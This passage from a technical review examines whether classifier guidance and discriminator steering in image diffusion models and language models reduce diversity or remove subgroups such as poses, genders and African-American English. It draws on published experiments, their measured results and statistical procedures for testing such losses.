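Welbl and colleagues illustrate the problem using a filter that generates four texts and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest. They calculated loss gaps of 0.09 to 0.13 on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four American ethnic groups. These are upper limits because the calculation uses a lower bound on the likelihood. The gaps look small and similar across groups, but they don't show that the filter treats the groups alike, since a classifier that flagged every text about a female actor could also leave only a small gap.

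The bound applies to filters that evaluate complete texts. Guidance that reweights every token can lower a text's probability at each position, so its loss gaps can be far larger. The bound is also looser for short texts. At n = 25, the same ε allows a gap of 0.18 nats per token. Multiplying the gap by the number of tokens represents the loss more accurately. In the example above, 0.044 nats per token becomes 4.4 nats per text, which corresponds to an 80-fold drop in the group's share.

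### A test procedure

The most direct way to find out whether guidance has removed a mode is to count the samples that belong to it. This requires defining the modes in advance by attributes that a person can check, such as pose, age, material or dialect. Albuquerque and colleagues had a language model propose an attribute for each of their concepts and then removed the ambiguous ones by hand. Coverage metrics can suggest modes that nobody thought of. When *CADMA* examined images from StyleGAN-XL, an older type of generator, the real photographs that the generated images did not cover included old-style aircraft and roosters. Modes found this way need to be confirmed on fresh samples, because a search through thousands of images will turn up some gaps by chance.

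People or a separate classifier should label the outputs, because the guiding classifier would repeat its own mistakes. An automatic labeller's errors can also hide the loss of a mode. If it wrongly assigns 1% of other outputs to a mode, that mode will still appear to make up about 1% of outputs after it has vanished. Error rates can also change with guidance. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Checking a sample of labels by hand at each guidance weight helps catch such changes.

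The same labeller should label the real reference data and the outputs at several weights, for example γ = 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each weight should use the same random seeds, because the starting noise also affects variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) describes a toy problem with nine modes, in which ordinary starting noise led to only five and a different choice of noise led to all nine. With fixed seeds and a deterministic sampler, one can also follow individual outputs across weights. If a seed gives a corgi from behind at γ = 1 and one from the front at γ = 5, that is direct evidence of a shift between modes. The pairing is weaker for text, because two runs diverge after the first token that differs.

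Each mode's share should be calculated only from outputs that satisfy the condition and are free of artefacts, with the rejected outputs reported separately. Otherwise, removing failures changes every mode's share. If a mode has kept its share, a Vendi Score computed within that mode on equal sample sizes can test for contraction.

The sample has to be large enough to detect the smallest mode of interest. The chance that a mode with share q is absent from n faithful samples is (1 − q)^n. For a 2% mode and 50 samples this is 36%, so its absence is only weak evidence of loss. It takes 149 samples to bring the chance below 5%. If a mode does not appear in n samples, its true share could still be as high as about 3/n, or 6% for n = 50.

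Detecting a partial loss takes more outputs. An 80% chance of detecting that a 2% mode has fallen to 1%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires about 1,800 outputs at each of the two weights. Detecting B's fall from 20% to 13.6% requires a little over 400. When there are many prompts and few outputs for each, an alternative is Albuquerque and colleagues' approach, which records for each prompt which setting shows more values of the named attribute and tests whether one setting wins more than half the time. With 86 prompts and no ties, 53 wins are enough at the 5% level. That test can show a general loss of variety across prompts, but it can't show what happened to any single mode.

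## What image experiments with classifier guidance show

Dhariwal and Nichol made the original measurements on ImageNet at 256×256, using an unconditional and a class-conditional diffusion model. They generated images with each model, first without a classifier and then with the classifier's gradient scaled by 1 and by 10, and compared the results with the whole training set. The table converts their scales to the total weight γ.

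| Generator | γ | Precision | Recall | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, no classifier | 0 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| Unconditional, s = 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.0 | 32.9 |
| Unconditional, s = 10 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.0 | 95.4 |
| Conditional, no classifier | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.9 | 101.0 |
| Conditional, s = 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.6 | 186.7 |
| Conditional, s = 10 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.1 | 283.9 |

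In the conditional model, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers recall from 0.63 to 0.52, and raising it to 11 lowers recall to 0.32. Precision rises from 0.69 to 0.82 and then to 0.88 over the same steps. FID is a poor indicator of the lost diversity, because it is better at γ = 11 than at γ = 1 even though recall, the share of real images with a generated neighbour, has roughly halved.

### Why people raise the weight above 1

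For the unconditional model, guidance at the theoretically correct scale (γ = 1) did not reduce recall, which was 0.65 compared with 0.63 without a classifier. But FID worsened from 26.2 to 33.0, and the samples did not look like the requested classes, even though the classifier assigned those classes a probability of around 50%. At a scale of 10, the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and a request for corgis produced recognisable corgis. People raise the scale above 1 to get images that match the requested class.

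The conditional model without a classifier has the same nominal target distribution, and its FID is 10.9. The difference in FID therefore probably comes from the trained networks or the approximations in sampling, not from the target. The classifier is clearly one of the problems, since it assigns a probability of 50% to images that a person would reject.

The recall of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Recall is computed over all 1,000 classes together, so a fox generated in place of a corgi still helps cover the real foxes. Unrealistic images can also raise recall, and precision fell in this row. The result shows that weak guidance left the overall variety intact, but not that the corgi images covered the range of real corgis. The conditional model is better for detecting mode loss because its images already fit their classes reasonably well before the classifier is added.

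### Do adversarial gradients cause the loss?

Following an image classifier's gradient often leads to a change in the pixels that is nearly invisible to people but switches the predicted class. Such a change is called an adversarial attack. Guidance also follows a classifier's gradient, so one possible explanation for the fall in recall is that the gradient pushes images towards meaningless patterns that the classifier happens to score highly.

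In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained a robust classifier, meaning one that has learned to resist attacks. They added the noise of a random diffusion step to a photograph, then altered the noisy image in up to seven small gradient steps, stopping as soon as the classifier mislabeled it. They then trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. A robust classifier's gradients tend to highlight features that people associate with the class, whereas an ordinary classifier's gradients look more like speckle.

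They used both classifiers to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional model at 128×128, where γ = 1 + s.

| γ | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

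From γ = 1 to γ = 5, recall falls by 0.28 with the ordinary classifier and by 0.26 with the robust one. The robust classifier should have reduced the fall much more if adversarial gradients were the main cause. The result fits the calculation for the ideal tilt, in which even a perfect classifier removes images that it classifies with less confidence. A robust classifier is trained on the same labels and presumably has low confidence on many of the same images.

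The classifier's gradients do seem to affect how much recall is lost in reaching a given precision. At a precision of 0.86, recall is 0.47 with the robust classifier and only 0.37 with the ordinary one. This comparison is arguably fairer than one at equal values of γ, since the two classifiers' gradients may differ in size. Guidance with an ordinary classifier therefore removes some variety without making images more realistic, but even with a better classifier, reaching high precision still lowers recall a good deal.

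Kawar and colleagues also support their case with a proof, which I think has less force than the experiment.

Adding the same function to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the predictions or the training loss, so ordinary training does not constrain those gradients. Guidance, however, uses the gradient of the normalised log-probability, log p(y | x). The added function does not affect guidance because the softmax cancels any term shared by all the logits.

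Selecting a setting by FID can also hide a loss of diversity. The robust classifier's best FID (2.85, at γ = 2) was better than the ordinary classifier's (2.97, at γ = 1.5), but its recall at that setting was lower, 0.56 compared with 0.59. Human raters preferred the robust classifier's images in 40.4% of their answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, but they compared only one pair of images at a time, which can't reveal a loss of diversity.

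### Comparison with BigGAN truncation

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image in one pass. BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, has its own way to trade variety for realism, called truncation. Its users draw the random vector from a normal distribution with the tails cut off, and a tighter cut gives more typical images.

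Dhariwal and Nichol compared guidance with ten levels of truncation on 128×128 images. Guidance gave a better FID at any given Inception Score. It also gave a better trade-off between precision and recall, but only up to a certain precision. Only truncation could reach higher precision.

They do not give a value for that threshold, but other results suggest that it is near 0.86. At 128×128, they list BigGAN-deep, the version they tested, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.35. Kawar and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached the same precision at γ = 5 with a recall of 0.37, so guidance had almost no recall advantage at that precision. The threshold can vary with the classifier and the resolution, though. The robust classifier reached a precision of 0.89 with a recall of 0.39, and at 256×256 the ordinary classifier reached 0.88 with a recall of 0.32, while BigGAN-deep had 0.87 and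 0.28.

Some changes to a generator give a much better or worse trade-off between realism and variety than either method. When Dhariwal and Nichol lowered the sampling temperature, which reduces the randomness of each denoising step, precision and recall were both low and the images were blurry. When they generated small images and enlarged them with a second diffusion model, precision at 256×256 rose from 0.69 to 0.72 while recall stayed at 0.63, so the images became more realistic without losing measured variety.

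### What falling recall leaves open

Recall falls when modes contract as well as when they vanish, so a fall in recall does not prove that any mode has vanished. Suppose 60% of real corgi photographs show the dog from the front and 40% from behind, and within each pose the lighting varies evenly from dim to bright. One generator produces both poses in the correct shares, but only in the brightest 60% of the lighting range. Another covers the full lighting range but never shows a corgi from behind. With large samples and features that capture both pose and lighting, each generator has a recall of about 0.6.

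A real loss of diversity can also be hard to detect from recall. If a mode that makes up 2% of the data disappears, recall falls by at most 0.02, and the ImageNet tables do not show which of the 1,000 classes lost it.

Dhariwal and Nichol compared random samples from BigGAN-deep with samples from their guided diffusion model at γ = 2. In these samples, only the diffusion model produced close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, cheeseburgers at different angles, and a tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding it. Moderate guidance had evidently not removed these kinds of image. But they judged this by eye, and they made no such comparison at γ = 11, where recall was far lower.

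They also raised the classifier's scale from 0 to 5.5 while keeping the starting noise fixed. Some images changed drastically and others hardly at all. The drastic changes could be switches from one mode to another, but nobody labelled the images. They then ran a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a real photograph, and generated an image from that noise. Without a classifier, the conditional model reproduced the photographs almost perfectly, but at γ = 3.5 the results were only roughly similar. That looks more like contraction than the loss of a mode, though the test covered only a handful of photographs.

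### Counting subgroups under classifier guidance

Counting labelled subgroups while changing only the guidance weight would settle the matter, but few studies have done this. At least three from 2025 and 2026 have. All three test classifier-free guidance (CFG), and only one also tests guidance by a separate classifier. They count people by gender or race, or handwritten digits by colour. None counts poses or settings on ImageNet, where the best-known recall losses occurred.

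Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a separate classifier for guidance in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They guided an unconditional model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, towards smiling faces and, in a separate test, towards blond hair. They tested eight scales from 0 to 13, where γ equals the scale. A different classifier, not used for guidance, labelled each face as male or female. Across the scales, the female share varied by 20.6 percentage points for smiling faces and by 39.2 for blond hair. In both tests, the gender mix shifted towards the majority group as the scale rose.

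Part of that increase is legitimate, because starting at γ = 0 includes the shift from all faces to faces that fit the request. By CelebA's labels, women make up about 58% of all photographs and about 94% of those with blond hair. A perfect sampler would therefore raise the female share by about 36 points between γ = 0 and γ = 1, which could account for most of the 39.2-point increase. Smiling is less closely tied to gender in this dataset, so its 20.6-point increase is better evidence that stronger guidance removed men it should have kept.

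When Kim and colleagues changed only the classifier, training another one to give men and women the same distribution of scores within each condition, the ranges fell to 3.5 and 12.4 points. The classifier's scores therefore caused much of the movement. However, a constant share would not be the right goal for blond hair, because it would preserve the proportions of the unconditional distribution.

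A second experiment avoids the problem with the baseline. Kim and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the red share rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and trained a class-conditional diffusion model on these images. At γ = 1, the model's red shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. They then guided the same model with two classifiers, one trained on the same images and one trained on a set with the colour proportions reversed. Guidance with the first classifier increased the share of each digit's majority colour, while guidance with the second increased the share of the minority colour.

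This is good evidence that guidance favours whatever the classifier associates with the condition, whether common or rare. However, the ideal tilt does not fully explain the result. A finished digit is recognisable by its shape in either colour, so an accurate classifier should be almost equally confident about both, and the tilted distribution should keep their shares nearly constant. The shift probably begins earlier in sampling, when the image is so noisy that colour is easier to make out than shape.

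### Subgroup counts under CFG

The CFG experiments cover more models and also include cases where the minority gains. Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations with three text-to-image models and labeled gender with an automatic classifier. On FLUX.2, released in 2025, the female share varied by an average of 15.9 points per occupation between γ = 1 and γ = 5.

Kim and colleagues could identify the majority gender for 25 of the occupations from US workforce statistics. They tried four wordings of the prompt for each occupation and compared the lowest guidance weight with the highest. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of the prompts for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of those for mostly female ones. They attribute the asymmetry to the model's unconditional predictions, which lean female and which classifier-free guidance (CFG)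 subtracts. When they shifted those predictions towards male, the asymmetry shrank.

Counts by race on Stable Diffusion 3, another text-to-image model, were just as mixed. For "author", the largest group's count rose and a minority's fell, while the opposite happened for "singer" and "scientist". The gender counts also have a labelling weakness, because Kim and colleagues discarded images when the gender classifier's confidence was below 0.7. If stronger guidance produces fewer ambiguous faces, the set of images counted changes with the guidance weight.

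Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, used datasets in which one subgroup dominates each class. In one dataset, nearly all the young faces are female and nearly all the old ones are male, and in another, each of two digits usually appears on its own background colour. The majority subgroup's share of the generated images rose with the classifier-free guidance (CFG) weight. This share could be lower than in the training data at low weights, but it was higher at high weights.

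Their test with ten digits and ten colours produced an exception. In the training data, 90% of the nines had a grey background. At γ = 13, none of the generated nines did, so guidance had eliminated the majority mode. Roos and colleagues attribute this to grey being at the centre of the colour range. CFG pushes images away from the average of all classes, and here that average is grey. Colours at the corners of the range, such as pure red and green, became more common instead.

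Other sampling settings can also shift the shares. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and changed only the number of denoising steps, the male share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. A test of guidance therefore has to keep the number of steps fixed. A test that starts at a high guidance weight can also miss most of the change. In Kim and colleagues' coloured digits, about two thirds of the shift under CFG occurred between the two lowest weights.

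Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, follow the same-seed procedure described earlier and add a margin of error that holds for all the weights at once, which would apply equally to a separate classifier. For K weights, N images per weight and a confidence level of 1 − α, it is

√( ln(2K/α) / (2N) )

Estimating how often a pose appears among images of a single class, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence across five guidance weights, takes about 1,060 images per weight. That is about 21 times the 50 images per class used in Kawar and colleagues' ImageNet evaluation.

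## What language-model experiments with discriminators show

The best-known experiments on text concern dialects and minority groups. In 2021 Xu and colleagues tested whether steering a language model away from toxic text also steers it away from African-American English and from harmless sentences that contain words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Their study is still the most direct test of this kind, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-2. They also mostly measured perplexity on existing tweets rather than counting what the steered model wrote.

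### Perplexity on dialect and identity text

Xu and colleagues detoxified the medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways. PPLM and GeDi use a discriminator to steer the model as it generates text. Output filtering generates ten texts and keeps the one that PPLM's toxicity classifier scores as least toxic. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) finetunes the model on nontoxic text, without a discriminator. Xu and colleagues trained all four on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. They dropped the comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, since the annotators disagreed about them.

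The test used tweets in African-American English and rewrites of the same tweets in White-aligned English, the paper's term for the variety associated with white Americans. Because each pair has the same meaning, a difference between the two sets can't come from the topic. A third set contained 1,000 tweets, each with at least one of 26 identity words. Perspective API was used to separate toxic from nontoxic tweets. This makes the test somewhat lenient, because it leaves out any harmless tweets that Perspective misjudges as toxic.

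Every method tested for perplexity raised it sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on nontoxic White-aligned tweets. Among nontoxic tweets, the increase was larger for those in African-American English and those with identity words than for White-aligned ones. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on nontoxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on nontoxic tweets with identity words. Without steering, the model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at a high steering strength ω, the ratio reached almost 400.

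They left filtering out of this comparison, reasoning that it acts after decoding and so has the same perplexity as the baseline. But the bound from Welbl and colleagues implies that a filter can remove most of a group's texts with little effect on the loss per token.

### What the perplexities can establish

By Bayes' rule, correctly conditioning on "nontoxic" multiplies a text's probability by P(nontoxic | text) / P(nontoxic), which is above 1 for any text that is less likely than average to be toxic. Perplexity on clearly harmless tweets should therefore fall slightly. Its 2.1-fold rise on White-aligned tweets is a sign that something went wrong, even without a comparison between groups. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the rise to the difference between the training comments and the test tweets. That difference may also be greater for African-American English, which the unsteered model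 already predicts poorly.

The 4.3-fold increase in perplexity is 1.46 nats per token, or about 29 nats for a 20-token tweet. The tilted distribution can't lower a text's log-probability by more than −γ ln c, where c is the classifier's probability that the text is nontoxic. If a badly biased classifier gave a harmless tweet a c of only 0.05, an exact sampler at γ = 1 would lower the tweet's log-probability by at most 3 nats, and a drop of 29 nats would require a γ of nearly 10. Classifier bias may explain why PPLM does more damage to identity tweets than to others, but it is unlikely to account for damage this large on its own. PPLM also changes the model's internal state at every token, which can degrade its predictions in ways that no tilt of the original distribution would.

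High perplexity also doesn't show that a group's share of the output has fallen. For a text x from group G,

P(x) = P(G) · P(x | G)

and a drop in either factor raises the loss. If P(G) falls, the model writes less often in the dialect, which is mode loss. If P(x | G) falls, the model may write in the dialect as often as before but in a narrower or stranger way. A few tokens can also dominate the average. Going from a ratio of 3 to a ratio of 400 takes 4.9 nats per token, or 98 nats over 20 tokens, and two spellings that the guide makes almost impossible could supply all of it.

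### Whether GeDi's steering was too strong

Xu and colleagues ran GeDi at ω = 0.3 for the perplexity comparison because Krause and colleagues' default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. Since ω is the exponent on the class probability, this setting appears to correspond to γ = 0.3, well below the value that gives the true conditional distribution.

If that reading is right, excessive sharpening can't have caused the harm at this setting. Below γ = 1, an accurate classifier and an exact sampler give a low-confidence group more than its reference share. In the earlier two-subgroup example, subgroup B would make up about 26% of the output at γ = 0.3, compared with 20% in the reference. If such a group loses share below γ = 1, the cause must be errors in the classifier or the way the sampler applies it.

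The conversion is complicated by GeDi's length normalisation. Let L be the log of the ratio between the text's likelihoods under the wanted and the unwanted class, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns L into a probability. With equal priors, plain Bayes gives a class probability of σ(L), while GeDi uses σ(αL/t) for a text of t tokens. Comparing how strongly each formula rewards a small increase in L gives an effective exponent:

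γ_eff = ω · (α/t) · [1 − σ(αL/t)] / [1 − σ(L)]

When the evidence is balanced (L = 0), γ_eff is ωα/t. If α equals t, the normalisation cancels and γ_eff is ω.

| Position t | ω = 0.3, α = 1 | ω = 0.3, α = 30 | ω = 30, α = 1 | ω = 30, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 6 | 180 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 | 30 |

*Effective exponent for text with balanced evidence, ignoring GeDi's token filter.*

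At ω = 0.3, the exponent is below 1 for most of a tweet unless α is very large. However, α is a learned scale, and training could increase it to compensate for the division by t, so the first few tokens could still get an exponent above 1. The harm at 0.3 therefore suggests classifier error but doesn't prove it.

The ratio of almost 400 probably comes from stronger steering. Without the token filter, reweighting by c^ω lowers a token's log-probability by at most −ω ln c. Adding 4.9 nats per token at ω = 0.3 would require an average class probability below one in ten million on African-American English. Most likely, the classifier's errors create a difference between the dialects, and a higher ω multiplies it.

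### Human ratings of the steered text

Xu and colleagues also had people judge generated text. They used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts and generated 30 more tokens. For each example, three crowdworkers compared a continuation from the original GPT-2 with one from a randomly chosen detoxification method and picked the better one on toxicity, topicality, fluency and style.

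Detoxification made the models less toxic, although filtering helped little because GPT-2 rarely produced a nontoxic continuation of a toxic prompt, even in ten attempts. Detoxification also usually lowered quality. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi less topical than the baseline, and every method except DAPT was less fluent. Quality was lower still on African-American English prompts, most of all in topicality, where annotators preferred GeDi only half as often as they did on White-aligned prompts. In one example, GeDi continued a White-aligned prompt with an ordinary clause and the African-American English version with gibberish about an unlimited number of visitors.

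This is better evidence of practical harm than perplexity, because it concerns text that the model wrote. But it doesn't count how many continuations were in each dialect, and a continuation can change the subject and stay in African-American English, or stay on topic and switch to White-aligned English. The style question, about which continuation better matched the prompt's tone, word choice and grammar, comes closest, but it only compares two outputs. The sample is also small. Four methods were assigned at random to 100 prompts, so each method's score may be based on far fewer than 50 prompts per dialect.

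The GeDi ratings and perplexities were probably measured at very different guidance strengths. To generate text, Xu and colleagues kept each method's original settings except for how they sampled tokens, which would put GeDi at ω = 30, a hundred times the value in the perplexity comparison.

Krause and colleagues had found no such drawback in their own evaluation. Their raters scored 100 texts per model, and GeDi cut average toxicity from 1.45 to between 1.13 and 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, with linguistic quality no lower than GPT-2's. But they took their prompts from a set of online comments and did not compare dialects. They also used greedy decoding throughout, because GeDi's filter sharpens the distribution and they wanted to compare models fairly on quality. Greedy decoding gives one text per prompt, so it can't show which alternatives the steering removed.

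### Bias in the toxicity labels

Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labels through two mechanisms. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English misjudge it as toxic. Marginalised groups are also frequent targets of abuse, so the words for these groups appear in many toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. A discriminator trained on such data then steers the generator away from both African-American English and the words for marginalised groups.

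*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African-American English. Davidson and colleagues found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. A later study by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

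The bias also appears in classifiers used outside research. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, examined Perspective and the open-source Detoxify models on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. In one example, Perspective scores a sentence protesting against police killings as more toxic when it contains a reclaimed slur than when "African-Americans" replaces the slur.

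Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave tweets in African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for White-aligned tweets. It scored 27.9% of the first group above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the second. If the score is a probability, the average chance of being nontoxic is 0.64 for one dialect and 0.74 for the other. Suppose that African-American English makes up 20% of a model's unguided texts, that every text gets its dialect's average score, and that the whole difference in scores is a mistake. An exact sampler guided by this classifier would produce the dialect 17.8% of the time at γ = 1 and 5.5% at γ = 10, and would nearly eliminate it at γ = 30, producing it 0.3% of the time.

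Some of the difference may not be a mistake, since these tweets, unlike Xu and colleagues' pairs, don't have matching content. The dialect labels are also estimates. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that they come from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and the locations they were sent from. Words that are common in a place can reflect its topics as well as its dialect.

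In their one comparison with human judgement, Welbl and colleagues prompted their unmodified model with tweets in each dialect and scored the continuations. Based on Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.72 for African-American English prompts and 0.59 for White-aligned ones. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations per dialect, gave average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the human ratings show no clear difference between the dialects, unlike Perspective's scores.

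The four methods that Xu and colleagues tested use the same biased data and show similar harm, which fits their explanation. But they did not rerun the experiment with different labels, and the results also fit the simpler possibility that any change to GPT-2 does the most damage to the kinds of text that were rarest in its training data. Testing a dialect that is just as rare in that data, but that annotators don't mistake for abuse, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

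### Filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues published the other main study in the same year. Its main results on topics and dialects come from filtering the training data, although people often cite it alongside Xu and colleagues as evidence about steering. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large web corpus, then retrained it from scratch after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. Even the mildest would have removed a tweet with the average score for either dialect.

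On Wikipedia sentences about people, the unfiltered model predicted those about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 nats per token, but filtering raised the loss more for those about women. Among four American ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but the largest increase afterwards, so filtering did not simply widen the original model's gaps. On tweets, filtering widened an existing gap, since African-American English started with a loss of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English, and its loss rose more.

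When the study's model trained with the strictest filter continued a set of web prompts, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", up from 4.1% for the unfiltered model. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These are shares of the flagged outputs, not of all outputs, so they don't show whether the model wrote about gay people more or less often. Filtering removed much of the truly toxic text, so the classifier's false alarms made up a larger share of the outputs that were still flagged. A discriminator with the same errors would steer a generator away from the texts it wrongly flags, but the study did not test this.

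Welbl and colleagues ran PPLM but measured only toxicity and text quality. PPLM reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts from 0.16 to 0.05. Raters found 96% of its continuations consistent with the prompt in topic and style, compared with 92% for the unmodified model. This is hard to reconcile with the poor topicality that Xu and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different prompts, and Welbl and colleagues discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating.

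### Partial repeats on GPT-2

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, tested several methods on GPT-2 Large. They took 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, swapped the gender to make pairs, and compared the perplexity of the generated continuations, which here measures fluency rather than how well the model predicts real text. DExperts steers generation by contrasting a small model trained on nontoxic text with another trained on toxic text. Their own method, UDDIA-t, uses PPLM's classifier but adjusts only a small set of the model's parameters, and it restarts with a smaller adjustment if the text's perplexity is too high.

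| Method | Chance of toxic output | Perplexity | Gender gap in perplexity | Gap relative to perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 24.6 | 5.50 | 22% |
| DAPT | 52.6% | 32.6 | 6.35 | 19% |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 35.0 | 10.46 | 30% |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.8 | 6.26 | 20% |
| UDDIA-t | 28.3% | 22.8 | 2.84 | 12% |

Yang, Yi and colleagues agree with Xu and colleagues that detoxification worsens the gap, but the last column suggests a narrower conclusion. With DAPT and DExperts, the gap grew a little, but overall perplexity grew faster. Only PPLM widened the gap relative to overall perplexity, and it barely reduced toxicity. UDDIA-t used the same classifier and roughly halved the original gap, though this is partly guaranteed because its restarts select for low perplexity. The results are a further sign that how a method applies the classifier can matter as much as the classifier's errors.

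A second 2022 study, *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues), came closer to testing for mode loss by counting words in generated text. It gave the same model 5,000 story prompts and 5,000 toxic prompts, and checked how many outputs contained any of the 26 identity words. With PPLM, the share fell from 0.030% to zero on the story prompts and from 0.151% to 0.048% on the toxic ones.

The change is in the same direction as in the 2021 result, but the counts are tiny. With 5,000 texts per set, one count fell from one or two texts to none, and the other from about eight to two. Zero in 5,000 is still compatible with a true rate of 0.06%, twice the rate without steering. If steering had no effect, a split of eight to two in that direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. On toxic prompts, some of the lost mentions may also have been abusive, and steering was meant to remove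 those.

In the same experiment, the diversity score did not show what happened to the minority topics, and for one method it moved the wrong way. That method, Xu, He and colleagues' own, reweights the ten most likely tokens to favour those to which a deliberately toxic copy of GPT-2 assigns low probability. On the story prompts, it raised the average share of distinct words and word pairs from 54% to 83%, while identity mentions fell by about half. PPLM lowered the score to 13%, mostly through repetition.

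Finetuning with a discriminator's score as a reward has given milder results than steering at generation time. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for every identity category except religion, where it rose from 71 to 95.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Current systems more often use a reward model, which scores a reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. Reward models are used mainly in training, but they can also replace a discriminator during sampling. A sampler can generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score, or it can reweight each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β steers more strongly. If r is the log of a classifier's probability, the second method gives the tilted distribution with γ = 1/β. A reward model that scores a dialect lower would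 therefore make that dialect rarer, as a biased toxicity classifier would.

Some reward models score African-American English lower than mainstream English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The models scored both the original mainstream English and a rule-based translation into African-American English. On the translations, they picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. All 17 gave higher scores to mainstream replies, even when the prompt was in African-American English. In that case the differences were 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

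The result is much weaker for natural text. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly from the tweet collection that Xu and colleagues used, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English and nine to African-American English. Either the automatic translations contain oddities that the models score lower, or the tweets, which Mire and colleagues scored without any prompt, are too unlike the replies that these models are normally given. Speakers of the dialect had rated the translation method's output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

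It is also uncertain how often a faithful assistant should reply in African-American English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A preference for replies in standard English might partly reflect what these users want. The right dialect is therefore harder to determine for a chatbot's replies than for a model continuing someone's own tweet, where the prompt sets the dialect.

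Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent preferences in ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The study kept each answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. The question's dialect significantly affected scores in eight of the ten models, but the direction of the effect depended on the task. Pooled over the models, rewards were higher with standard English on algorithm problems and with African-American English on logic and planning, and all of these effects were small. Because the answers' dialect never varied, the results can't show which dialect a steered model would write in.

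*The Dialect Tax* also shows that the starting gap persists in newer language models. Nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families all had a higher loss on African-American English than on the same problems in standard English. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of about 1.75. That is lower than GPT-2's ratio of three, but it was measured on reasoning problems rather than tweets, so the two ratios don't show how much has improved.

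Both studies score fixed texts and do not steer a generator. They show that a biased guide is still plausible, but not that it removes a dialect from a current model's output. The later GPT-2 experiments gave only partial and mixed support to Xu and colleagues' central result, and these two newer studies do not test it again.

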